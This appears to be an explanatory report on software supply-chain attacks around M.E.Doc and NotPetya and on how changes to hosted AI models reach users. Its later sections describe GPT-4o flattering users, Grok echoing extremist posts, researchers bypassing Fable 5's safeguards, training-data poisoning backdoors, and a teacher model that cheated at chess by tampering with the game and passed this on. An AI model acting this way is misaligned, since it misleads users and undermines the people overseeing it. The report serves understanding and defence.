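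*YUL* (2026) points out that cooldowns leave projects on old versions for longer, sometimes with flaws that attackers already know. Critics cited by Socket, a security company, say that sophisticated attackers will wait out the delay. Datadog, which recommends a one-week cooldown, concedes that patient attackers may do so, and that malicious code takes longer to discover if it does nothing on installation. The M.E.Doc attackers left their June backdoor in place for five days before using it, even though they apparently had no cooldown to evade.

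Paterson objects in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that those who wait rely on others to get hacked first. In the formula, F(d) falls if everyone waits and nobody looks. He is partly right, since some of the early warnings about M.E.Doc came from victims complaining on its forum. But security companies also scan new packages without being the author's customers, and they can keep doing so while everyone else waits. Paterson himself remarks on how good automatic scanners are becoming.

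He would rather have the registry hold every new release for a few days before anyone can install it, as the Linux distribution Debian does for 2 to 10 days before a package enters its testing version. The registry would also tell a package's maintainers that a release was waiting, so the real owner of a hijacked account could object. This seems better than asking every project to set its own delay, but it would have done little for M.E.Doc. Intellect Service ran its own update server, which the attackers could control when they needed to, and they hid the backdoor in releases the company expected to send out.

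### Faster attacks

How long users can safely delay an update depends on how quickly attackers use new flaws, and AI may be making them faster. Releasing a fix also helps attackers, because they can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. In the attacks that Di Tizio and colleagues collected, attackers first used roughly 40% of the flaws before the flaws were made public and another 27% within a month afterwards. Those attacks took place before AI systems could help attackers much.

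More recent evidence suggests that attackers are fast but does not isolate the effect of AI. SentinelOne cites Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches, which found that attackers were exploiting flaws in edge devices on a large scale by the day the flaws were made public, or earlier. Organisations took a median of 32 days to fix them. Edge devices, such as firewalls, connect directly to the internet, so these findings probably overstate the danger to an accounting program on an office computer.

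SentinelOne also describes Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that used an AI coding assistant to target about 30 organisations. The AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, including finding flaws and writing exploits, though with limited success. This account is good evidence that AI can do such work, but it doesn't measure how much sooner attacks now come after a fix is released.

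If AI speeds up attacks, r rises, and more updates are best installed immediately. If AI also helps scanners expose bad releases sooner, most of the benefit of waiting comes within the first day or even the first hours. Both changes favour shorter waits, so the popular seven-day wait may already be too long for a security fix.

Companies could avoid part of the dilemma by treating security fixes separately from other updates. In the study by Di Tizio and colleagues, a company that updated only in response to published flaws, with a month's delay, was open to 61% of the campaigns and needed 44 updates over twelve years. One that installed every update with the same delay was open to 58% but needed 357. Installing fewer updates also gives a hijacked supplier fewer chances to deliver a backdoor. But suppliers often put fixes and new features into the same update, so customers who need the fix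 have to install everything else too.

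## Which safeguards on software updates would have stopped it?

The attackers needed customers to install a backdoored update and the backdoor to carry out a command on 27 June. Checks in M.E.Doc's updater could have stopped only the first of these steps. The attackers wrote the backdoor themselves, so it ran whatever commands the server sent and skipped any check that Intellect Service might have added. Cisco Talos found that the backdoor decrypted its commands with a key consisting of the numbers 0 to 23 in order.

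An encrypted connection would not have helped either, because the intruder redirected the traffic from M.E.Doc's own server. A customer's computer would have correctly confirmed that it had connected to that server.

How well other checks would have worked in April, May and June depends on where the attackers added their code. They may have changed the source code, tampered with the computer that built the finished program, or swapped the finished file on the update server. Talos found one clue that points to a swap. On 22 June, the day the last backdoored update came out, the server was already passing requests to an outside machine. The redirect on 27 June covered all traffic to the update server. If the one on 22 June did too, the attackers could have replaced the update while customers were downloading it. But they may have used that redirect only to collect the backdoor's first reports.

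### Code signing

To sign an update, a supplier first runs the finished file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing a single character of the file changes the fingerprint completely. The supplier then computes a signature from the fingerprint with a private key that nobody else has. Customers' copies of the program contain the matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot create them. Before installing an update, the program recalculates the fingerprint and rejects the file if the signature doesn't match.

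Signing updates would have stopped the attackers from swapping in a malicious one on the server, as long as Intellect Service kept the private key somewhere else, such as on a device connected only to sign releases. It would not have stopped a change to the source code or the build, because the company would have signed the backdoor itself, as SolarWinds did in 2020.

The attackers might also have stolen the key. Talos concluded that stolen credentials gave them access to much of the company's network, so they could probably have reached a key kept on an ordinary office computer. CNCF suspects they did take signing keys, although according to other accounts the company had none.

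Windows can also check signatures, which might have interfered with the commands of 27 June. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft tightens Windows security with app transparency and user consent* (2026), Microsoft plans to let only properly signed applications, services and drivers run by default. NotPetya had no valid signature, so a strict enough version of this rule would have blocked it. But users and administrators can approve exceptions, and M.E.Doc's customers would have needed one if the program was unsigned. The backdoor could also run ordinary Windows commands, which are enough to delete a company's files.

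### The Update Framework

Ordinary code signing fails if someone steals the one key. The Update Framework, a design that Justin Cappos and other researchers developed around 2010, divides the authority among several keys with different jobs:

- The root keys sign the list of all the other valid keys. Their holders keep them offline and rarely use them.
- The targets keys sign the list of update files and their fingerprints.
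- The snapshot key signs a record of which lists are current, so that an attacker cannot mix old and new ones.
- The timestamp key signs a short-lived confirmation that this record is the newest, so that an attacker cannot hide a new release by repeating an old answer.

The snapshot and timestamp keys usually sit on a server because the supplier uses them often. With only those two keys, an intruder could keep customers on an old version but could not make them accept a new file. The intruder would also need the targets keys for that, and a supplier can require signatures from several people.

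Suppose three employees each hold a targets key and any two must sign. If attackers have a 10% chance of stealing each key, independently of the others, their chance of getting at least two is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%, compared with 10% if there were only one key. In a small firm, though, one administrator can often get into everybody's computer. The thefts are then not independent, and the second and third keys add little protection.

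The Update Framework would have helped against the M.E.Doc attackers in the same cases as ordinary signing, but one stolen login would have been less likely to defeat it. It could not have stopped a backdoor in the source code or the build unless the people signing the release had found the backdoor, because their signatures show only that they approved the file.

### Public logs and reproducible builds

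A public log of released versions lists the fingerprint of every update, and nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. The log's operator combines the fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one fingerprint represents the entire log. Outsiders keep copies of this final fingerprint. Changing or removing an old entry would change the final fingerprint, so it would no longer match their copies. Checking that a log of a million releases contains a particular one takes only about 20 fingerprints, because 2^20 is roughly a million.

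The updater then rejects any file that is not in the log. If the attackers had swapped M.E.Doc's file on the server, they would have had to add their version to the log, where Intellect Service could have noticed a release it had not made. But someone would have had to check the log, and Intellect Service, which reportedly had not updated its servers since 2013, might not have done so.

A log doesn't help if the supplier unknowingly releases the backdoor. Reproducible builds can catch some of these cases. Two people who build a program from the same source code normally get slightly different files, partly because the build tools write the time into each one. If the supplier removes these differences, the same source code produces identical files. Anyone with the source code can then rebuild the program and compare fingerprints. A mismatch means someone altered one of the copies during or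 after the build.

This check would probably have worked best of all the checks on the updates themselves. It would have exposed a swapped file or a compromised build computer, provided the attackers did not also control the computer that did the checking. It would have missed a backdoor in the source code, but the eleven clean releases suggest that the attackers had not permanently changed the master copy.

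But M.E.Doc's source code was secret, so outsiders could not have made the comparison. Intellect Service would have had to rebuild each release on a separate machine, or pay an auditor to do it about every five days. A full installation was about 1.5 gigabytes, according to ESET, and making a program that large reproducible would have been a big job for a small family firm.

As a simpler, partial check, the company could have downloaded each update as a customer would and compared it with the copy it had meant to release. This would have revealed a file swapped on the server, unless the attackers recognised the company's own computers and sent them the clean file.

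### The arithmetic of a staged rollout

In a staged rollout, a supplier gives an update to a small share of users first and to more only if nothing goes wrong. The number of users exposed to a bad update is:

E = N × (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ)

N is the total number of users, s₁ is the share who receive the update in the first stage, and s₂ is the share added in the second. The sum stops at stage k, the stage under way when somebody notices the fault.

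About 1 million computers ran M.E.Doc. Suppose Intellect Service had sent each update to 1% of them on the first day, another 9% on the second, 40% on the third and the remaining 50% on the fourth.

| When somebody notices the fault | Computers exposed |
|---|---|
| Day 1 | 10,000 |
| Day 2 | 100,000 |
| Day 3 | 500,000 |
| Day 4 or later | 1,000,000 |

Releasing an update in stages works well against crashes, because users notice them on the first day. If CrowdStrike had first sent its faulty file to 1% of the 8.5 million computers that the file disabled, and waited two hours before sending it to the rest, the file would have disabled about 85,000.

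The M.E.Doc backdoor would have caused no visible trouble on any of the four days. The attackers used it on 27 June, the sixth day, when every customer would have had it. They could also have tracked the rollout through the backdoor's requests. A supplier can slow an update's spread, but attackers with a dormant backdoor can wait until the last stage to do harm.

A slower rollout would have helped only if the attackers had kept to the same timetable. If Intellect Service had spread the June update evenly over two weeks, about 36% of the computers (5 ÷ 14) would have had the backdoor by the start of 27 June. But the attackers could have planted it earlier, and a two-week rollout is awkward for a program that is updated every five days. A slower rollout would not have slowed the commands of 27 June, because they were not sent out as a software update.

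### Protecting the update server

The commands depended on M.E.Doc's server, so ordinary precautions there might have stopped them. The intruder logged in with an administrator's stolen credentials. Requiring a second proof of identity, such as a code from the administrator's phone, could have blocked that login, but the web shell on the server might still have given the attackers another way in.

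A firewall that kept the update server from contacting unknown machines would have blocked the redirect to France. It would have needed to be a separate device, because an intruder with root access can switch off a firewall on the server itself. The attackers could still have answered customers directly from M.E.Doc's server, but that would have left more evidence there.

The company could also have read its logs. Talos later found entries there from 22 June, and an administrator who had looked into them that day would have had five days to act.

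### What customers could have done

Customers decided which rights M.E.Doc had and what the computer running it could connect to, even though they couldn't see inside the program. The backdoor had the same rights as M.E.Doc, so if the program ran with an ordinary user's rights, NotPetya could not have read other people's logins from memory or replaced the master boot record. The command that apparently started NotPetya would also have failed, because it put the file in the Windows folder, where ordinary users cannot save anything.

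The attackers could have got round this with the backdoor's other commands. NotPetya could then still have encrypted the user's documents and attacked unpatched computers with EternalBlue. The rule is also inconvenient, because a program that updates itself often needs administrator rights to replace its files. An accounts department would have had to ask the IT staff every five days to install an update.

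Talos advised organisations with ties to Ukraine to put systems there, and software like M.E.Doc, on a separate network with only the access their work required. At Maersk, this would probably have confined NotPetya to the Ukrainian office. The barrier between networks would have had to block file sharing and remote administration, which NotPetya used to spread. The office would also have needed its own administrator accounts, so that a password stolen in Odessa would not work in Copenhagen. A firm operating only in Ukraine would have needed barriers between its own departments.

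Maersk could also have restricted where its administrators logged in. Idaho National Laboratory agrees with Adam Banks, Maersk's former technology chief, that the 26 June login to the M.E.Doc server made the rapid spread possible. Many companies now allow domain administrators to log in only to domain controllers and a few dedicated computers. Under that rule, whoever took the inventory that day would have used a lesser account that worked only on that server. NotPetya would then have had to find a powerful login elsewhere, which is much harder on a patched network.

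For a multinational, separate networks and restricted logins were the best protection. They would have worked without anyone knowing about the backdoor, wherever the attackers had inserted it.

Offline backups would not have stopped NotPetya, but they would have made recovery faster and more certain. The power cut in Ghana had in effect turned one of Maersk's domain controllers into an offline backup. If Maersk had copied a domain controller to a disk every week and then unplugged the disk, it would have lost at most a week of changes to accounts and passwords.

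The timing of a backup also matters. Idaho National Laboratory points out that backups made after the malware had altered a computer would have hindered recovery. A backup from 26 June would not have contained NotPetya, but a backup of the M.E.Doc server from that day would have contained the backdoor.

After the CrowdStrike outage, Microsoft observed that organisations with recent restore points recovered faster. A restore point is a saved state of Windows, normally stored on the same disk. Restore points protect well against a faulty update but would have been almost useless against NotPetya, which made the disk unreadable.

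| Safeguard | What it blocks | Would it have worked here? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code signing | Files altered after signing | Only against a swap on the server, with the key out of reach | Keeping the key safe |
| The Update Framework | The same, even if attackers steal some keys | As above, but harder to defeat | A new updater and several key holders |
| Public log | Releases the supplier did not make | Only against a swap, and only if the company watched the log | Constant attention |
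| Reproducible builds | Changes during or after the build | Probably, if a separate machine checked every release | A lot of work for a small firm |
| Staged rollout | Faults that show quickly | No | Slower delivery of fixes |
| Secure update server | Intruders and redirected traffic | Possibly, including on 27 June | Modest equipment and staff time |
| Few privileges | Theft of logins, locking of the disk | Partly | Help from IT for every update |
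| Separate networks | Spread beyond the local office | Yes for multinationals, less for local firms | Less convenient shared systems |
| Restricted administrator logins | Theft of powerful logins | Very likely at Maersk | Extra accounts and machines |
| Offline backups | Permanent loss of data | No, but recovery would have been faster | Storage, testing and some recent data |

### What suppliers now have to do

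The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and flaws in their products that attackers are already using. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. The final report on an exploited flaw is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, and the final report on a severe incident is due within a month.

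The European Union's act includes an example of a severe incident in which an attacker gets malicious code into the channel for security updates. This closely matches what happened at Intellect Service. Manufacturers should also tell their users about such incidents and any steps users can take to limit the damage.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs the website for these reports. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that the site's first version did not connect automatically to companies' systems, so staff had to enter each report by hand. ENISA upgraded the site on 4 November 2026, according to the agency's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*.

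The reporting duty would not have stopped the attack on 27 June, even if it had existed and applied in Ukraine. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* explains that the 24 hours start when the manufacturer is reasonably certain of an incident, after any initial assessment it needs. Talos found the intruder in the logs on 1 July, so on that evidence the warning would have been due on 2 July.

The reporting duty could have made more difference in May. Customers' reports can make a manufacturer aware of an incident, and M.E.Doc's users were already complaining on its forum about infections. If the company had investigated and found the backdoor then, it would have had to warn the authorities about a month before NotPetya. But the act does not allow fines against small firms that miss the 24-hour deadline, and a supplier like Intellect Service might well count as a small firm.

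Most of the act's other rules apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to distribute updates securely, but the act's essential requirements don't specify how. Where automatic security updates are appropriate, they must be on by default, and users must be able to postpone them or switch them off. Manufacturers must also separate security fixes from new features where technically feasible. Products sold before that date are exempt from these rules unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them, but the reporting duty already covers them.

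Official guidance on releasing updates safely is voluntary. In a guide written with the FBI and Australia's cyber security centre, CISA (2024) advises suppliers to try an update on their own staff, then on a few customers, before gradually releasing it more widely. It also recommends an emergency stop and a rehearsed way of returning to the previous version. The clean M.E.Doc update in May apparently removed the backdoor by accident. A rollback would have done the same if anyone had known about the backdoor, but it could not have repaired disks that had already been wiped.

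CISA also accepts that customers should have some control over when they install updates, but discourages them from staying on old versions. It would rather suppliers improve their releases until customers no longer feel a need to wait.

Microsoft has more power than CISA over companies that make security software for Windows. Microsoft's *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (2024), written after the CrowdStrike outage, describes gradual release as a core principle. A year later, Microsoft required gradual release from members of its programme for antivirus makers. According to Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), they must send updates to successive groups of computers and monitor the results. Microsoft also staggers updates to Defender, its own antivirus program, and lets customers set up their own groups.

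Microsoft's *What's next* announced in November 2026 that security products could now do more of their work outside the kernel, the core of Windows, where one fault can crash the whole computer. ilSoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11* cautions that suppliers will not all switch immediately, and reports that Microsoft's timetable covers eight of them. The changes are meant to prevent another crash like CrowdStrike's. They would not have affected M.E.Doc, because it was an accounting program and the attackers caused its crashes deliberately.

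Safeguards on updates have spread unevenly. iPhones and Android phones accept only signed apps, while Windows has traditionally let people run unsigned programs after a warning. Since 2019, the tools for Google's programming language Go have by default checked most public packages against a public log. The Linux distribution Debian can reproduce more than 90% of its packages in its own tests. The car industry has a version of The Update Framework called Uptane.

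Most of these examples come from open-source projects or very large companies. Small suppliers of closed business software, such as Intellect Service, rarely publish how they build and sign their updates, so customers usually can't tell which of these safeguards their suppliers use. Companies also have good reasons not to advertise their own defences, so it is hard to know how many restrict administrator logins or keep a domain controller's data offline.

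## How can one change to a widely used AI system reach all its users?

M.E.Doc's customers had a copy of the program on their own computers, so they could in principle refuse an update or keep an older version. Most people who use AI have no copy of the model. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok are hosted models, meaning they run on their suppliers' servers and the user's computer only sends questions and displays answers. When the supplier changes the model, users get the new version with their next question without installing anything, so they can't postpone the change.

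### Who can change an AI product

An AI model's behaviour comes mainly from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A supplier can replace a hosted model's weights at any time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates in about a year to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT.

The supplier can also edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message, without changing the weights. This is quicker because it requires no training. Changes to the filters that block dangerous requests, or to the software that passes requests to servers, can also affect the answers people get.

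Companies that build products on a hosted model can often ask for a particular dated version, but only while the supplier offers it. Three researchers at the University of Zurich wanted to repeat an experiment that others had done by giving OpenAI's models extra training, but OpenAI had withdrawn that service, so they had to use different models (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026, *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*).

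Some suppliers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. The supplier can't alter or recall those copies, so users can keep a version they like for years. They also keep its flaws until they replace it, and anyone who trains a new model from the copy may pass the flaws on. If a program automatically fetches the newest weights, the download becomes an update channel through which the supplier can change the model its users run.

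| | Hosted model replaced | System prompt or setting edited | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can make the change | The supplier | The supplier, sometimes a single employee | The publisher for new versions, the holder for an existing copy |
| Whom it reaches | Everyone who uses the product | Everyone who uses the product | Whoever downloads the new version |
| How soon | Hours to days | Almost at once | Whenever each user chooses |
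| Can users refuse it? | Rarely, though developers can sometimes keep a dated version | No | Yes |
| Can it be undone? | Yes, in about a day for GPT-4o | Yes, by restoring the old text | Only copy by copy |

About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, put the figure at 800 million that October. By comparison, M.E.Doc ran on about a million computers. Firms are adopting AI more slowly than individuals. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 20% of EU firms with at least ten employees used some form of AI in 2025, including kinds unrelated to chatbots.

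### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew a hosted model from all its users on the day the US government ordered it to block some of them. It had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of security partners. On 12 June at 5:21 pm Washington time, it received an export-control order that barred every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from both models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

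The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days later, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July. Mythos 5 had returned a few days earlier for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objects that this was routine defensive work. It says it tried the same demonstration on eight other models, some much weaker, and all eight could produce it. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down. But the government's stated worry, which Bove describes as hostile users bypassing the safeguards, was also about what people might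 do with the model. Neither side claimed that Fable 5 had malfunctioned or that anyone had hijacked it.

Anthropic protested that the government was recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Fable 5 had been out for three days, so that figure probably includes everyone who could have used it, and presumably far fewer had. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so a customer could switch to one of them the same evening. M.E.Doc's customers needed weeks to install a substitute.

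When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. An older model, Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests instead. Users are notified when this happens, but they cannot choose the old filter.

The suspension also shows how a company can depend on one supplier without realising it. Customers can reach Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as well as Anthropic's own, so a firm that spreads its work across three clouds for safety may still be using one model. Anthropic has announced that Tata Consultancy Services will give Claude to 50,000 employees and build products on it for clients in finance, healthcare and government. It has also announced that DXC Technology will integrate Claude into systems that banks and airlines use.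 Those clients' own customers may never hear of Anthropic, just as most of Maersk's staff had presumably never heard of M.E.Doc.

### The update that flattered people

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version turned out to be sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be a safety problem, partly because many people were asking ChatGPT for very personal advice.

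In one stage of training, the model writes answers, and the supplier scores them and adjusts the model to favor the kinds that score well. The April update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score. This and several other changes had each looked useful alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the part of the score that had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its standard tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and went by the users' reaction.

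This small trial resembled the first stage of a staged rollout, which would have caught CrowdStrike's faulty file within minutes. The trial missed this fault because the fault made people happier with the product. A larger trial might well have strengthened confidence in the wrong conclusion.

OpenAI could see by Sunday that something was wrong, and late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the worst of the behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the old model. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the old version back first, and Altman said on Tuesday 29 April that paying users would follow later that day, according to The Decoder (2025). The episode lasted about five days.

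OpenAI expected the update to be subtle, so it didn't announce it properly. Users whose chatbot suddenly praised every idea therefore hadn't been told about a new version that might explain the change.

### Two bad changes to Grok

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions publicly on the social network X. On 14 May 2025 it began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. According to VentureBeat, xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 am Pacific time. Whoever made the change had got round the company's review process and specified how Grok should answer on a political topic.

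xAI did not name the person. Grok itself blamed a "rogue employee" when users asked, but that is no evidence, since a chatbot has no special knowledge of who edited its prompt.

Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the behaviour stopped within a few hours and that many of the replies were deleted. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI had reversed the change but did not say when. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident in February. This time the company promised stricter checks on prompt changes, a round-the-clock monitoring team, and public copies of Grok's prompts.

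Less than eight weeks later, Grok was praising Hitler. According to xAI's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July had reactivated some old instructions. Staff noticed the bad replies the next morning. The update was live for 16 hours, until the company switched off Grok's replies on X.

xAI found the cause by taking out instructions and observing what changed. The offending lines told Grok to be blunt, to match the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. None of them mentions Hitler or Jews, and a reviewer could easily have let them through. But when users posted extremist views, an instruction to match their tone led Grok to join in.

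The July fault apparently came from code that inserted the old instructions, so outsiders had little chance of catching it beforehand by reading the published official prompt. Round-the-clock monitoring doesn't seem to have helped much either, if nobody noticed the fault until morning and the replies continued until mid-afternoon.

### A month of worse answers from Claude

The faults in Anthropic's Claude in August and September 2025 were far less dramatic but lasted much longer. Claude's weights had not changed, and Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the faults to three separate bugs in the systems that run the model.

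On 5 August, Anthropic's software began sending some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for very long documents, which gave worse answers to ordinary questions. At first this affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread work among its servers made the error much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

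A second bug, introduced on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into program code. A third bug affected how Claude chooses each word. The model calculates how likely every possible next word is, then picks from the most likely ones. Since late 2024, a temporary patch had stopped the software from sometimes discarding the most likely word. Engineers removed the patch on 26 August because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem, but this exposed a deeper bug that the patch had been hiding.

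Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until late in the month. It rolled back the second bug on 2 September and the third between 4 and 12 September. It began fixing the first on 4 September, but the correction did not reach all of Anthropic's own platform until 16 September or Amazon's until 18 September. Meanwhile, on 12 September, Anthropic posted a notice in *Model output quality* (2025) that it had dealt with every cause and saw no ongoing problems.

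| Change | Went live | Supplier noticed | Undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2025 | 24–25 April | By 27 April | 29 April |
| Grok, May 2025 | 14 May, about 3:15 am | Unknown | Apparently the same day |
| Grok, July 2025 | 7 July, about 11 pm | Next morning | Replies switched off after 16 hours |
| Claude, wrong servers | 5 August | Late August or after | 4–18 September |
| Claude, stray characters | 25 August | By 2 September | 2 September |
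| Claude, choice of words | 26 August | By 4 September | 4–12 September |

These times come from the suppliers and are hard to check, except in Grok's case, where the replies were public. Much as with the hijacked software updates, people noticed obvious changes sooner than subtle ones. People reported Nazi slogans within hours and flattery within days, but it took weeks to establish that some answers had become slightly worse.

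### Why a change in behaviour is hard to notice

Anyone could see that a computer locked by NotPetya was broken. A harmful change to a chatbot can be hard to detect from a poor answer, because chatbots make mistakes even when working normally and often word their replies differently when asked the same question twice. Users also have no record of what the old version would have said.

Rare faults are also hard to detect with tests. Suppose a supplier checks a model every day with 500 new questions and it normally gets 90% right. Chance alone moves the score by about 7 questions in either direction (√(500 × 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 6.7). If 0.8% of requests went to the wrong server, and all of those answers were wrong, the score would fall by fewer than 4 questions (450 × 0.008 = 3.6), which the normal variation would hide. For the fall to be three times the normal variation, the supplier would need nearly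 16,000 questions a day.

At the peak of 16%, the score on the same test would have dropped obviously, by 72 questions. But a test can show this drop only if it runs on the servers that customers use, and Anthropic did not promise to run such tests continuously until afterwards. Its tests also missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake and can still reach the right answer.

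Anthropic's fault also affected users unevenly. Once a conversation had gone to the wrong server, later messages tended to go there too. A few people therefore got one bad answer after another, while most saw nothing unusual and might have thought the others were exaggerating. The fault was harder to find because Anthropic's privacy rules, which are good ones, restrict its engineers' access to conversations.

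Asking for a dated version of Claude would not have helped a developer, because the fault was in the servers, not the model. For a similar reason, staying one version behind did not protect CrowdStrike's customers in 2024.

A supplier can look for a fault only after someone has thought of it, a difficulty that tests with right and wrong answers don't have. Before the April update to GPT-4o, OpenAI's researchers had discussed sycophancy but had never included it in their pre-release checks.

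### Poisoned training data

Someone at the supplier had to make all these changes. An outsider could also influence a model through data poisoning, which means planting text where the supplier will collect it for training. Language models learn mostly from text on the public web, which almost anyone can add to.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make larger models safer because they learn from more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training 72 models from scratch. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

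The researchers chose a harmless backdoor that was meant to make a model write normally until it met a certain phrase, then produce gibberish. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, followed by the phrase and random words. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 of these documents into the training data of models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. To see whether the backdoor worked, they measured how unpredictable each model's writing became after the phrase.

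The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion weights, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training data. An earlier study had assumed that an attacker controlled 0.1%, which would have been about 155,000 documents of the same length.

Souly and colleagues also gave finished models extra training, teaching Meta's Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share, even when the researchers increased the clean data for Llama from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

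This is strong evidence that size alone does not protect a model, at least up to 13 billion weights. It is weaker evidence about ChatGPT or Claude, because their suppliers filter the data and, after the main training, train the models further to be helpful and safe. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive that. In a related experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Producing gibberish is also simple to learn, and a backdoor that made a model do something complicated might need more documents.

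An attacker who poisoned training data would have much less control than M.E.Doc's attackers, who could choose the hour their malware went out. Someone who plants text on the web can't be sure that a supplier will train on it, and has to wait months for the next model before finding out.

### Traits passed from one model to another

A flaw might also spread from model to model. Developers often train a small, cheap model, called the student, to imitate the answers of a larger one, called the teacher. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that the student can pick up the teacher's habits from answers unrelated to those habits, an effect they called subliminal learning.

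van der Weijden and colleagues describe the basic experiment and repeated it. They told a teacher that it loved, say, pandas, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed anything that was not a number and trained a student on 10,000 of the lists. A second student, for comparison, learned from lists by a teacher with no favourite animal. Then they asked both students to name their favourite animal. The first student named the teacher's animal more often in many cases, although it had seen only numbers.

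The largest effect in these experiments involved politicians. A version of Qwen, a Chinese model, named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers after learning from a teacher model that favoured him, compared with 0.06% for the control student. But Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after learning from teachers that favoured them, and Ministral, a European model, hardly changed.

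A filter would probably have missed the numbers that carried a preference for pandas. The researchers trained a simple statistical program to distinguish those numbers from ordinary ones, and it was barely more accurate than guessing.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubt that the effect matters much outside the laboratory. LoRA leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additions to them, which takes less computation than retraining them all. The transfer was strongest with additions of medium size and disappeared when they retrained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student model named wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in its training, but in only 13% without it, not far above the 9% of an untrained model.

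The transfer also seems to need two closely related models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports an experiment in which Qwen and OLMo, an American model, were each trained on numbers generated by the other. Preferences for cats, dogs and tigers did not transfer in either direction. In the original experiments too, the teacher and student had to start from the same base model.

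In October 2026 a team that included three of the original researchers showed that a student model can pick up more than simple preferences from its teacher. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in lists of words, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The student's accuracy at counting rose from 27% to 60%. A student trained on an ordinary teacher's answers to the same questions did not improve.

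Training on a teacher model's numbers also passed on a backdoor. The teacher answered in French whenever a question contained a woman's name. A student model trained only on the teacher's numbers did the same for about 24% of such questions, and never for questions with men's names. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at chess by tampering with the game. Its student cheated in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the same model without that training.

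These results show that subliminal learning isn't limited to harmless preferences, but they don't resolve the objection about training methods, because those experiments trained every student with LoRA. In some of them, the student needed both the teacher's text and the probability the teacher assigned to each of 32 possible next words. Outsiders who copy a hosted model's answers normally can't get probabilities in that detail. A supplier that trains a new model from one of its own has full access to them, and is also more likely to start both models from the same base.

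## Have AI tools already carried malicious code to their users?

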